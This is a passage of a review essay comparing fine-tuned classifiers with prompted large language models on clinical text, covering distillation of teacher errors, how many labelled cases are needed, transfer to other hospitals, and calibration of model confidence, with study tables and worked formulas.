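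*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant test. Models read reports of head scans and decided whether a brain bleed was acute, subacute, chronic or a mixture of old and new. The researchers trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 2,000 real reports labelled by GPT-4o, and compared this with training on 2,000 reports that GPT-4o had invented. They also compared a version of Gemma that writes its answer with one that has a scoring layer like an encoder's. Radiologists labelled the 100 test reports, 19 of which described no bleed.

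| Model | Macro-F1 (95% confidence interval) | Reports without a bleed that got a label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 85.0 (77.8–91.1) | 0 of 19 |
| Gemma, real reports, written answer | 84.5 (77.7–90.8) | 0 of 19 |
| Gemma, real reports, scoring layer | 79.2 (67.3–86.2) | 4 of 19 |
| Gemma, prompted | 66.7 (55.5–74.7) | 1 of 19 |
| Gemma, invented reports, written answer | 64.5 (52.3–72.9) | 2 of 19 |
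| Gemma, invented reports, scoring layer | 63.5 (48.0–73.9) | 8 of 19 |

Training on GPT-4o's labels for real reports closed nearly all of Gemma's performance gap, while training on invented reports closed none of it. The scoring layer did somewhat worse than written answers, but its results were still improving as the training set grew.

GPT-4o and its student had similar scores, but the test contains only five subacute and six chronic bleeds. Missing one of the five subacute cases would lower a model's macro-F1 by almost 3 points. The confidence intervals are therefore wide, and the results are weak evidence of how either model would do on a few hundred such cases.

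Labelling the 2,000 reports and training the final model cost about $6. The researchers estimate that running Gemma locally costs about a fifteenth as much per report as GPT-4o at its standard price. Running it locally also keeps the reports inside the hospital.

### The mistakes that a student inherits

The radiology scores show how closely a student model can reproduce the errors of its teacher, GPT-4o. The published F1 and accuracy figures imply that both models found all six chronic bleeds, but GPT-4o wrongly gave that label to 13 other reports and the student to 14. Both found all 40 acute bleeds, with seven false positives each, and made no mistakes on the other two categories. The difference between GPT-4o's score of 85.0 and the student's 84.5 therefore comes from a single extra false positive.

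Mansuri and colleagues found that the models often confused chronic bleeds with other dark areas on a scan, such as old strokes. They suggest that the student model overused acute labels because it was trained only on reports with a bleed. But GPT-4o had no such training and raised just as many false alarms, so it is more likely that the student learned them from its teacher or that the reports are ambiguous.

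Errors of this kind do the most damage in rare categories. A student model can average out its teacher's random mistakes over many cases, but it learns a consistent mistake as if it were a rule. In the test set, GPT-4o labelled 19 reports chronic, and only 6 of those labels were correct. If its chronic labels were as unreliable in the 2,000 training reports, most of the student's examples of chronic bleeding were wrong. A radiologist could have checked the few hundred chronic labels in a day or two, which would probably have helped more than labelling another thousand reports automatically.

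If a classifier learns an LLM's mistakes, a test that uses the LLM's own labels won't reveal them. In *Resolution Meets Reduction*, Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to find 30 abnormalities in reports of abdominal scans, using labels from the open-weight LLM GPT-OSS-120B. It reached a macro-F1 of 95.7, but the test labels also came from the LLM. The score shows that the encoder copies the LLM well, but a perfect copy would score 100 even if the LLM was often wrong. *SHIELD* (2026), a project on removing personal details, avoided this problem by reserving all its expert-labelled notes for testing.

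### Feeding an LLM's vectors to an ordinary classifier

A simple classifier can also take an LLM's vectors as input, as described earlier for coded records. In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) kept the LLM's weights fixed, gave it up to 4,096 tokens of text per patient, and used logistic regression to classify the resulting vectors.

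The table compares the average AUROC of the method, boosted trees and CLMBR, a model trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. The first two columns cover 15 tasks on other Stanford data, and the last covers the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

| Model | All Stanford tasks | New diagnoses, Stanford | New diagnoses, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) | 75.5 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
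| Boosted trees | 71.9 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| CLMBR | 76.9 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2 and CLMBR vectors together | 78.6 | 72.5 | |

The LLM's vectors beat the trees overall at Stanford, but nearly all of that lead comes from predicting abnormal laboratory results, where the vectors scored 86.5 and the trees 72.8. The text given to the LLM included each patient's latest values for blood measurements such as sodium, potassium and platelets. The trees used counts of how often each item appeared in the record, so they may not have had those values. If so, the lead comes from better input, and trees given the same values might do as well.

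Qwen2's vectors were no better than the trees for new diagnoses at Stanford. Those tasks include lupus and celiac disease, with only 20 and 21 positive test cases, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The vectors led by 2.4 points across 23 diseases in a much larger group of people from UK Biobank. Combining Qwen2's vectors with CLMBR's raised the overall average at Stanford, which suggests that the two models capture different information. For diagnosis, though, the combination added only about one point to Qwen2's score.

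## How much labelled data does a classifier need, and does it hold up elsewhere?

On short tables of measurements, a trained classifier needs roughly 15 to 50 labelled patients to match an LLM. On clinic notes, the figure was a few hundred in one older study. These numbers apply to common categories, and a rare category can require many thousands of labelled notes. Trained classifiers often lose accuracy at a new hospital, but in most tests there they have still matched or beaten prompted LLMs.

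### Where the curves cross

A learning curve plots a classifier's score against the number of labelled cases in its training set. It usually rises steeply and then flattens. A zero-shot LLM uses no labelled cases, so its score is a horizontal line on the same graph. The crossover point is the number of cases at which the classifier reaches that line.

Researchers often fit a power law to the curve. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) does this for chest X-rays, to estimate how many images a team must label to reach a target AUROC. A common form is

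$$S(n) = S_\infty - b\,n^{-c}$$

where $S(n)$ is the score after $n$ labelled cases, $S_\infty$ is the ceiling, and $b$ and $c$ describe how far below the ceiling the model starts and how fast it approaches. Setting $S(n)$ equal to the LLM's score $L$ gives the crossover point:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{b}{S_\infty - L}\right)^{1/c}$$

Suppose the ceiling is 90, $b$ is 100 and $c$ is 0.5. The classifier overtakes an LLM that scores 80 after 100 cases, one that scores 85 after 400, and one that scores 88 after 2,500. It never overtakes an LLM that scores 90. A modest improvement in LLMs can therefore make an old crossover figure far too low, and most published figures come from LLMs released in 2024 or earlier.

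Learning curves are also least reliable at the smallest training sizes. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), which studies general text, notes that fine-tuning on few examples is unstable, so a single run can land well above or below the average. Small-sample results also look too good when researchers choose the settings with a large labelled development set, which a team with only 50 labels would not have.

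### Ten to fifty patients

*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) compared the two approaches on three small datasets. The models predicted death within 30 days among 1,205 patients with sepsis, spread to the lymph nodes in 462 patients with stomach cancer, and which of two forms of acute leukemia 584 patients had. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 received 10, 20 or 50 labelled cases in the prompt. Logistic regression, two tree-based methods, and two neural networks pretrained on artificial tables (TabPFN and TabICL) were trained on the same cases. All three datasets came out after the LLMs' training data ended, so the LLMs can't have memorized them.

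With ten training patients, both LLMs had a higher AUROC than all five other methods on every dataset, with scores from 78 to 94. With 20, they were still clearly ahead of every other method for sepsis and stomach cancer, but not for leukemia. With 50, they no longer had a clear lead over every other method on any dataset. The LLMs' scores also varied much less with the choice of training patients. This matters because a hospital with only ten training patients can't tell whether its sample is lucky.

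The LLMs' lead came from their prior knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced the column names with codes, rescaled the values and labelled the outcomes 0 and 1, the LLMs' performance fell to the level of the other methods. Removing only the units made no difference.

A sample of ten patients also had only one or two cases of the rarer outcome, since about 16% of the sepsis patients died and 12% of the leukemia patients had the rarer form. A classifier can learn very little from one case. The study did not test the LLMs without labelled cases, so it doesn't show how much those cases helped them. Bigan and Dufour own shares in a company that develops predictive models.

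*Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) reaches a similar figure on 32 tables, not all of them medical. With no labelled examples, medium and large LLMs performed about as well as a newer version of TabPFN did with 16. So on tables, an LLM's general knowledge seems to substitute for between a dozen and 50 labelled cases. *ClinicRealm*'s comparison with networks trained on ten patients is consistent with this. The boosted trees at Vanderbilt were trained on thousands of records, far past the point where a classifier overtakes an LLM.

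### A few hundred notes

Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the clearest crossover between a fine-tuned classifier and an LLM on clinical notes, in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*. The task was to classify notes from epilepsy clinics at the University of Pennsylvania by whether the patient had recently been free of seizures. They trained a medical encoder, Bio+ClinicalBERT, on 0 to 700 notes in steps of 70, and compared it with a zero-shot LLM on 300 other notes. The LLM was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023, so the result is out of date.

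The encoder performed worse than Llama 2 when trained on 140 or fewer notes, and significantly better only when trained on 420 or more. When trained on all 700, it was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for Llama 2.

That crossover depends heavily on the prompt. Llama 2's accuracy ranged from 50% to 74% across four prompts. Only the best prompt, which gave the date of the note in a separate message, beat always choosing the most common answer. With the first prompt, which reached 62%, the encoder would probably have needed fewer notes to catch up. A current LLM would almost certainly handle dates better than Llama 2, and if it scored above 84%, even 700 notes would not have been enough for the encoder to match it.

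Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, studied the much shorter phrases that doctors at three Oxford hospitals gave as their reason for prescribing an antibiotic. The researchers labelled 4,000 phrases with 11 categories, such as urinary or respiratory infection. Scores rose noticeably as the training set grew from 250 to 1,000 phrases, but improved little after that. With all 4,000 phrases, Bio+ClinicalBERT reached an average F1 of 97, weighted towards common categories, while zero-shot GPT-4 reached 71.

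This task was easier for the encoder because doctors reuse the same phrases, such as "UTI". The 4,000 labelled phrases covered 84% of the prescriptions they came from, so most test prescriptions probably contained a phrase that the encoder had already seen. A hospital whose doctors repeat phrases in this way would benefit too, but this learning curve is a poor guide to how much labelled data a classifier needs for long notes.

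Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* that 600 labelled discharge notes are enough to train a classifier. They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of ten diagnoses in MIMIC-III, using vectors from an encoder. For all ten, training on 600 notes gave at least 95% of the accuracy reached with 10,000.

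This standard is lenient. If a classifier is 80% accurate with 10,000 notes, 76% accuracy meets it, although guessing would score 50% on a balanced set. The paper describes the diagnoses as randomly chosen, but they appear to be the ten most frequent codes in the database. Even the least frequent of them, acid reflux, occurs 6,326 times. The figure of 600 is therefore useful for a condition like high blood pressure, but it can't be applied to a rare disease.

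The ten curves also differed in steepness, rising faster when the notes contained more words that strongly indicated the diagnosis and fewer irrelevant ones. For diabetes, a classifier trained on 1,000 notes already relied on "diabetes", "metformin" and "dm".

Tasks with several categories can need more labelled data. *SynthEHR-eviction* trained models to sort notes about patients' housing and other social problems. On the housing categories, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored a macro-F1 of 75 with 200 samples, 85 with 3,000 and 91 with 5,000. Its score then fell to 85 with 10,000, which the paper treats as a sign of overfitting, though it could also be variation between training runs.

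### Cases per category

A classifier learns to recognise a disease mainly from patients who have it, so a total such as 600 or 1,000 notes is a poor guide to whether there are enough examples of a rare category. With 1,000 labelled notes, a category that applies to 1% of patients has about ten cases, though by chance it could have 4 or 17. If a hospital sets aside a fifth of the notes for testing, about eight cases remain for training and two for the test. Recall on two cases can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the hospital could not tell whether the classifier works for that category.

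To collect $m$ cases of a category with share $\pi$, a team that labels notes at random needs about

$$N = \frac{m}{\pi}$$

notes. The Spanish study of rare diseases suggested a minimum of 25 cases. That takes 2,500 training notes for a category at 1% and 25,000 for one at 0.1%. A team can save work by searching the records for likely cases and labelling those first. The category will then be more common in the training data than in the hospital, so the classifier will assign it too readily unless the team corrects for the difference.

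As with Turner syndrome in the Madrid notes, a category needs fewer cases if doctors describe it consistently. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, fine-tuned 11 LLMs on 1,477 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Colombia and tested them on 109 symptoms and other concepts. Scores varied widely for concepts with few training examples and less for those with more. "Hypothymia" (low mood) was fairly rare in the training data, but doctors word it consistently, and every model had an F1 of at least 89 on it. Scores stayed low for "adverse effects", a broad concept with many possible wordings. A list of search patterns beat all 11 models on cocaine use and electroconvulsive therapy, because doctors usually word each of these in only two or three ways.

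Pretraining on medical text can also make up for scarce labels. At Oxford, Bio+ClinicalBERT had an F1 of 84 on its weakest category, which the paper says had 14 training samples. Plain BERT, pretrained on books and Wikipedia, scored 23 on its own weakest category.

A hospital can also pretrain a model on its own unlabelled notes. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way at NYU Langone Health in New York. After fine-tuning on 100 labelled examples, Lang1's AUROC was 17.9 points higher than that of a same-sized model with extra training on published biomedical text. The gap was smaller with more labels. Training Lang1 cost about $180,000, so this is an option for large health systems.

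Adding invented cases seems to help less. In *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026) sorted sentences from people with HIV by what was keeping them from taking their medicine. Only 129 of the 11,023 real training sentences were about money or housing. The researchers added 259 LLM-written sentences on these topics, but found such sentences repetitive and generally poor, and had to check them by hand.

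On data from new sources, the best fine-tuned model had an F1 of 67 for this category. Six of the eight prompted LLMs scored higher, and the best, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, reached 83. The test had only 54 such sentences, so the ranking is uncertain. But the result fits the pattern that prompted LLMs compare best where labels are scarcest, since recognizing a worry about rent doesn't require having read this clinic's messages.

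### What changes at another hospital

A classifier learns the relationship between notes and labels in its training data. Distribution shift means that the data it later receives differ from the data it learned from. If $x$ is a note and $y$ its label, the data follow a joint distribution

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The distribution of notes, $p(x)$, changes when another hospital has different patients, templates or abbreviations. The distribution of labels for a given note, $p(y \mid x)$, changes when that hospital defines a category differently. A difference in the categories' base rates usually changes both distributions.

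A zero-shot LLM has not been fitted to either hospital's data, so it has no advantage at one that it would lose at the other. Its accuracy can still change, because some notes are harder to read than others. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Llama 3.3's recall for suicidal thoughts was 100% on one collection of notes and 80% on another.

An LLM can therefore serve as a rough control. If both models do worse at a new site, the notes there are probably harder to classify. If only the classifier does worse, it has probably learned features specific to its training hospital. Ojemann and colleagues' study shows both patterns. They trained their encoder on notes by epilepsy specialists, then tested it on 100 notes by other neurologists and 100 by clinicians outside neurology.

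| Author of the notes | Fine-tuned encoder | Zero-shot Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy specialists | 84% | 74% |
| Other neurologists | 67% | 76% |
| Clinicians outside neurology | 52% | 49% |

The encoder's score fell by 17 points on the other neurologists' notes, while Llama 2's did not fall, so the encoder had evidently adapted to the way epilepsy specialists write. Both models did badly on the notes from outside neurology, which may contain too little information about seizures for any model to do well.

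The 9-point gap on the neurologists' notes amounts to nine of the 100 notes. The paper reports it as significant, but its test compares repeated samples of those same notes, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

### Both kinds of model at a new site

Few studies test a fine-tuned classifier and an LLM on the same data from a new source. The table gives F1 scores for three that do. In the HIV study, the new data came from online forums and a Quebec information service. In the antibiotic study, they came from a hospital in Banbury, about 30 miles from Oxford. *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* looked for drug names in death records, and the Qwen3 model it tested was adapted to coroners' records.

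| Task | Model | Original source | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV messages | BERT, fine-tuned (110 million parameters) | 85 | 64 |
| HIV messages | Flan-T5-xl, fine-tuned (3 billion) | 83 | 71 |
| HIV messages | GPT-4.1, five solved examples | | 62 |
| Antibiotic prescriptions | Bio+ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 97 | 98 |
| Antibiotic prescriptions | GPT-4, zero-shot | 71 | 86 |
| Overdose deaths | BioClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 99.8 | 96.6 |
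| Overdose deaths | Qwen3 (1.7 billion), three solved examples | 98.4 | 96.8 |

BERT scored slightly higher than Flan-T5-xl on the original data but 7 points lower on the HIV messages. Testing only at the original clinic would not have revealed this gap, which Ma and colleagues attribute to smaller models' tendency to overfit. On the HIV messages, BERT still did about as well as GPT-4.1, the best of the prompted LLMs, and Flan-T5-xl did clearly better. Some of the fine-tuned models' losses may be due to harder sentences in the HIV messages. GPT-4.1 can't be used to check this because it was not tested on the original data.

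Models transferred less well to new data when judging risk than when identifying the type of problem. Ma and colleagues also trained models to rate how likely each patient was to miss doses. Flan-T5-large did best on new data, but its macro-F1 still fell from 79 to 57. Human annotators also agreed less on the risk labels.

Banbury was an easy test of the encoder's apparently perfect transfer, because both sites serve the same county and many of the phrases were probably the same. GPT-4's score rose 15 points there, which suggests that the Banbury prescriptions were easier or had a more favorable mix of categories. The encoder's lead over GPT-4 shrank from 26 points to 12.

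Medical pretraining helped on the overdose records, where plain BERT scored only 72.3 on the new data. But on the HIV messages, which patients had written in everyday language, the medical versions of BERT scored 63 and 65, about the same as plain BERT.

Fine-tuned LLMs seem to transfer fairly well. Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested theirs at a second Colombian hospital, where macro-F1 fell by 2 to 16 points. The larger models lost less, and all of them still beat their own zero-shot scores. The same clinicians labelled the notes from both hospitals, so the test covers differences in wording and patients but not in how hospitals define a category. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, four LLMs fine-tuned for diagnosis were 16 to 19 points more accurate at a second institution than the untuned versions.

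In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-24B on German notes from a sleep clinic in Bern and tested it on English discharge summaries from Boston. Macro-F1 across six common conditions, such as diabetes and high blood pressure, was 92 in Bern, and performance was lower in Boston. The labels may explain part of the drop, since doctors labelled the Bern notes, while the Boston labels came from ICD codes. The researchers didn't run the untuned model on the Boston notes, and it might have done just as well as the tuned one, since Mistral could already read English and recognize diabetes.

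### Does a local classifier need to travel?

A hospital that trains a classifier for its own use may not care how it performs elsewhere. It trains on local records so that the classifier fits local habits, and it can retrain if those habits change. On this view, poor results at other hospitals are a reason not to buy a classifier trained somewhere else, but a hospital could still build its own.

The reply is largely right for common categories. NYU's results suggest that a local model can keep performing well for some years. Lang1 had a mean AUROC of 85 across five tasks on notes from 2024, although the labelled notes for one task, readmission, ended in May 2021. The best zero-shot LLM, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 72.5 and came close to Lang1 only on predicting death.

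Lang1 also performed well outside New York. For predicting readmission in Boston, the version fine-tuned on New York notes came within 1.2 points of the version fine-tuned on Boston notes. Llama 3.2, a general model of the same size, did 2.5 points better in Boston when trained on the New York notes than when trained on the Boston notes. New York had about ten times as many labelled notes, so for Llama 3.2 the amount of data seems to have mattered more than whether it was local.

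Retraining takes little work when the labels come from routine records, as readmissions and discharge codes do, but much more when clinicians have to read the notes. For the seizure study, three people labelled each of 1,000 notes, and a hospital that changed its note template might have to repeat some of that work. With an LLM, the hospital would need new labels only to check that the prompt still worked.

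A single hospital may not see enough cases of a rare disease to train a classifier on its own records. If a disease affects one in 5,000 admissions, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would see about four cases a year and need about six years to collect 25. Hospitals can collect cases faster by pooling their records, but the classifier then has to work across different authors, templates and coding habits from the start.

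## Can the model's stated confidence be used?

An LLM's stated confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but it tends to be too high and changes with the prompt. A hospital can correct it using labelled local cases, then use the corrected confidence to set thresholds and choose which cases a person reads. This works worst for rare categories, which models often miss with high confidence.

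### What a probability is for

A bare label looks the same whether the case is obvious or doubtful. With a probability, a hospital can set the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a missed case costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{\text{alarm}}$, in money or in harm. For a patient whose probability of disease is $p$, staying silent costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ on average, and raising an alarm costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$. The alarm is the better choice when

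$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The threshold is 5% if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad.

A probability also allows deferral, in which the software classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to staff to read.

Both uses depend on calibration. If a model assigns 30% to patients whose real risk is 3%, a threshold of 5% will flag nearly everyone. Yet most studies of clinical language models measure how well a model ranks patients, with little attention to calibration, according to *CURA* (2026), a paper on correcting such models.

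### How to check calibration

The usual check is a reliability diagram. Researchers group patients into bins by the model's stated probability. Each bin becomes one point on a graph, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the disease on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean the model overestimates the risk.

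Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert o_m - c_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of patients in bin $m$, $N$ is the total, $c_m$ is the average stated probability and $o_m$ is the observed share. With several categories, researchers often use the same formula to compare a model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label is correct. An invented example with 1,000 patients shows the calculation:

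| Average stated probability | Patients | Patients with the disease | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 24 (4%) | 1 point |
| 30% | 300 | 45 (15%) | 15 points |
| 80% | 100 | 50 (50%) | 30 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.08. This average is small even though the model is off by 30 points for the patients it rates as highest risk, who are the ones a hospital would act on.

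A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, either. A program that gave every patient the hospital's base rate would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 50.

### Predicting death after a brain hemorrhage

An LLM's probabilities can be misleading even when its ranking is fairly good, as a July 2026 study by Kuo, Chen and colleagues shows. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compared XGBoost with GPT-5.3 Instant at predicting which intensive care patients with a spontaneous brain hemorrhage would die in hospital. Both models received the same 18 items recorded on admission, such as coma scores, the pupils' reaction to light and whether the patient needed drugs to maintain blood pressure. XGBoost was trained on data from 1,016 patients at three hospitals. The test set had 435 other patients, of whom 86 (about 20%) died.

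GPT-5.3 had no training on the task and estimated each patient's probability of death under four prompts. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5, then at a "balanced" threshold for each model and prompt. Specificity is the share of survivors that a model does not flag.

| Model and prompt | AUROC | Deaths caught at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 | Balanced threshold | Deaths caught there | Specificity there |
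|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 91.3 | 58% | 95% | 0.16 | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.3, zero-shot | 87.4 | 97% | 56% | 0.86 | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5.3, few-shot | 86.1 | 99% | 38% | 0.86 | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5.3, chain-of-thought | 86.8 | 90% | 65% | 0.88 | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-5.3, few-shot and chain-of-thought | 86.4 | 90% | 67% | 0.74 | 74% | 76% |

At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.3 flagged between 77 and 85 of the 86 patients who died, while XGBoost flagged only 50. But GPT-5.3 over-called, also flagging roughly 115 to 216 of the 349 survivors, compared with 17 for XGBoost. When each model's threshold balanced missed deaths against false alarms, XGBoost did better on both. It flagged 71 of the patients who died, with 60 false alarms, while GPT-5.3 flagged 64 or 65, with about 85.

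XGBoost's recall at 0.5 is low mostly because of the threshold. For a well-calibrated model, the threshold that maximizes recall plus specificity equals the base rate, because patients with a predicted risk above the base rate are more typical of those who die than of those who survive. XGBoost's balanced threshold of 0.16 is close to the 20% death rate, while GPT-5.3's thresholds are far from it.

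Kuo and colleagues did no formal calibration analysis and warn readers not to treat these thresholds as direct evidence of miscalibration, but their published rates allow a partial check. With the zero-shot prompt, about 149 patients had a stated risk of 86% or more, and 65 of them (44%) died. About 88 more had a stated risk between 50% and 86%. Even if every patient's stated risk was at the bottom of its range, the average across all 435 patients would be about 39%, twice the actual death rate. By contrast, XGBoost gave 67 patients a risk of at least 50%, and 50 of them died, so its high scores look realistic.

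The balanced thresholds somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The paper attributes them to the Youden index, which is recall plus specificity minus 1, but for three of the four prompts the index is higher at a threshold of 0.5 than at the published one. With few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting, for example, the index is 0.57 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.50 at the published threshold of 0.74. The published thresholds apparently equalize recall and specificity instead of maximizing the index, so GPT-5.3's best threshold by the Youden index may be much closer to 0.5.

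The study's design also limits how far its results apply to LLMs in general. The solved examples in the few-shot prompts were all patients who died, which could easily have raised the probabilities the model gave the other patients. For each prompt, Kuo and colleagues submitted all 435 patients in one batch through ChatGPT's web interface, so the model may have applied one rough rule to everyone instead of weighing each case. They ran each prompt once, so some of the difference between prompts could be variation between runs. The results are good evidence of how a chatbot handles a pasted spreadsheet of patients, but weaker evidence of how an LLM performs when it receives one patient at a time.

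Still, the over-calling is consistent with other studies. Brown and colleagues' calibration curves for GPT-4 were also far from the diagonal, and a medical model in *MedJev* predicted an average 31.2% risk of death for hospital patients, of whom 2.6% died.

### Four confidence scores for one answer

Researchers can get a confidence score from an LLM by asking it for a number, reading its token probabilities, or running it several times and counting how often the answers agree. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) applies these methods to a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, for whom the model answered appendicitis.

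When asked for its confidence, the model gave 60 out of 100. It answered "appendicitis" in 10 of 15 runs (67%). The word consists of three tokens, "append", "icit" and "is", with probabilities of 0.32, 0.97 and 1.00. Their average is 76%, but the probability of generating the whole word is their product, 31%. The average is misleading because the second and third tokens are almost certain once the model has written the first. The 15 runs used a setting that makes likely answers even more likely, which helps explain why the share was 67% and not 31%.

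These numbers all describe how the model generates text, not the probability that the patient has appendicitis. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether they predict the correct diagnosis.

#### Asking for a number

Current LLMs report fairly realistic confidence on exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six LLMs 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, then had each model rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

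| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject, from an average expected calibration error of 0.041 on skin disease to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine.

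Boie and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each specialty, using 100 questions each. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 by chance. The best scores in the table may therefore be largely noise, but GPT-4o's is too high to be explained that way.

Good calibration on medical exams doesn't carry over to predictions about patients. The model in *MedJev* had an expected calibration error between 0.028 and 0.063 on three sets of medical questions, but 0.286 when predicting deaths in hospital. Strong models answer about 90% of multiple-choice exam questions correctly, so a model that habitually states 90% confidence is nearly calibrated on them. The same habit produces large errors when only 2.6% of patients have the outcome.

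#### Token probabilities

If an LLM states 90% confidence in every answer, staff can't use that number to find its mistakes. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs from 2024 or earlier on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. Their stated confidence was nearly always above 80, whether the answer was right or wrong, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 51 and 70. The probability of the token for the chosen answer letter did better for every model, with an AUROC between 70 and 87.

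GPT-4o had the highest score on both measures. It was right 98% of the time when its token probability was at the best cutoff, close to 100%, and 66% of the time when the probability was below the cutoff. A hospital could plausibly use a split like this to decide which answers to check.

Token probabilities have drawbacks, though. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because those services did not provide token probabilities at the time. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) adds that training on human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots helpful, makes the probabilities less reliable.

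Confidence scores are also harder to interpret when the model can name any disease. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues used a small LLM to measure how predictable each proposed diagnosis was, given the case description. In about nine lists out of ten, the correct diagnosis was more predictable than the average wrong one. But the AUROC over all candidates was only 67, and the method did not reliably rank the correct diagnosis above the strongest wrong one. The name of a common disease is probably easier to predict than that of a rare one regardless of the case, which would put rare diseases at a disadvantage.

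#### A comparison on a fixed label set

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant comparison for classification. It tested six small open-weight LLMs, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on sorting 669 published case reports into seven categories. The table shows results averaged across the six models. The third column is the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones.

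| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC for spotting errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 46% | 76.0 | 0.33 |
| Stated number | 54% | 69.5 | 0.16 |
| Agreement across eight wordings of the prompt | 52% | 69.4 | 0.21 |
| Agreement across repeated runs | 77% | 58.4 | 0.19 |

Token probabilities were the best method for spotting errors but had the worst calibration. This is possible because error detection was measured by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. With this method, one of the six models, AlpaCare-7B, was right in only 5% of cases, and its average confidence was more than 90 percentage points above its accuracy.

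Agreement across repeated runs gave the most accurate answers but barely helped identify the wrong ones. This may be because Sharma and colleagues generated the answers with little randomness, so a model would usually repeat its answer whether it was right or wrong. More randomness might make agreement more informative, and larger models could behave differently.

Sharma and colleagues propose an alternative in which the LLM writes sample descriptions of each candidate disease, and software measures how closely the real case resembles them. The method detected errors with an AUROC of 92. However, a much simpler classifier using the same kind of text vectors was about as well calibrated (ECE of 0.015 against 0.017) once recalibrated on labelled cases. The new method's advantage is therefore clearest where a hospital has no labelled cases.

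### Does the answer stay the same?

An LLM picks each token partly at random, so the same note can get a different label in another run. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of LLMs distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement between runs under identical conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement when something specific changes, such as the user or the set-up.

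Average scores can hide changes in individual labels. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, researchers ran an LLM three times on the same 408 labeling decisions. Its overall performance barely changed, but any two runs disagreed on 14 to 20 labels (95.1% to 96.6% agreement). If the labels were diagnoses, each disagreement would mean that a patient's classification depended on chance.

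*Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* found a similar contrast when LLMs graded clinical summaries five times. Scores were highly consistent for every model, at 0.88 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect, but chance-corrected agreement on the ratings ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. Claude gave identical ratings every time, while the small Mistral 7B was among the less stable models.

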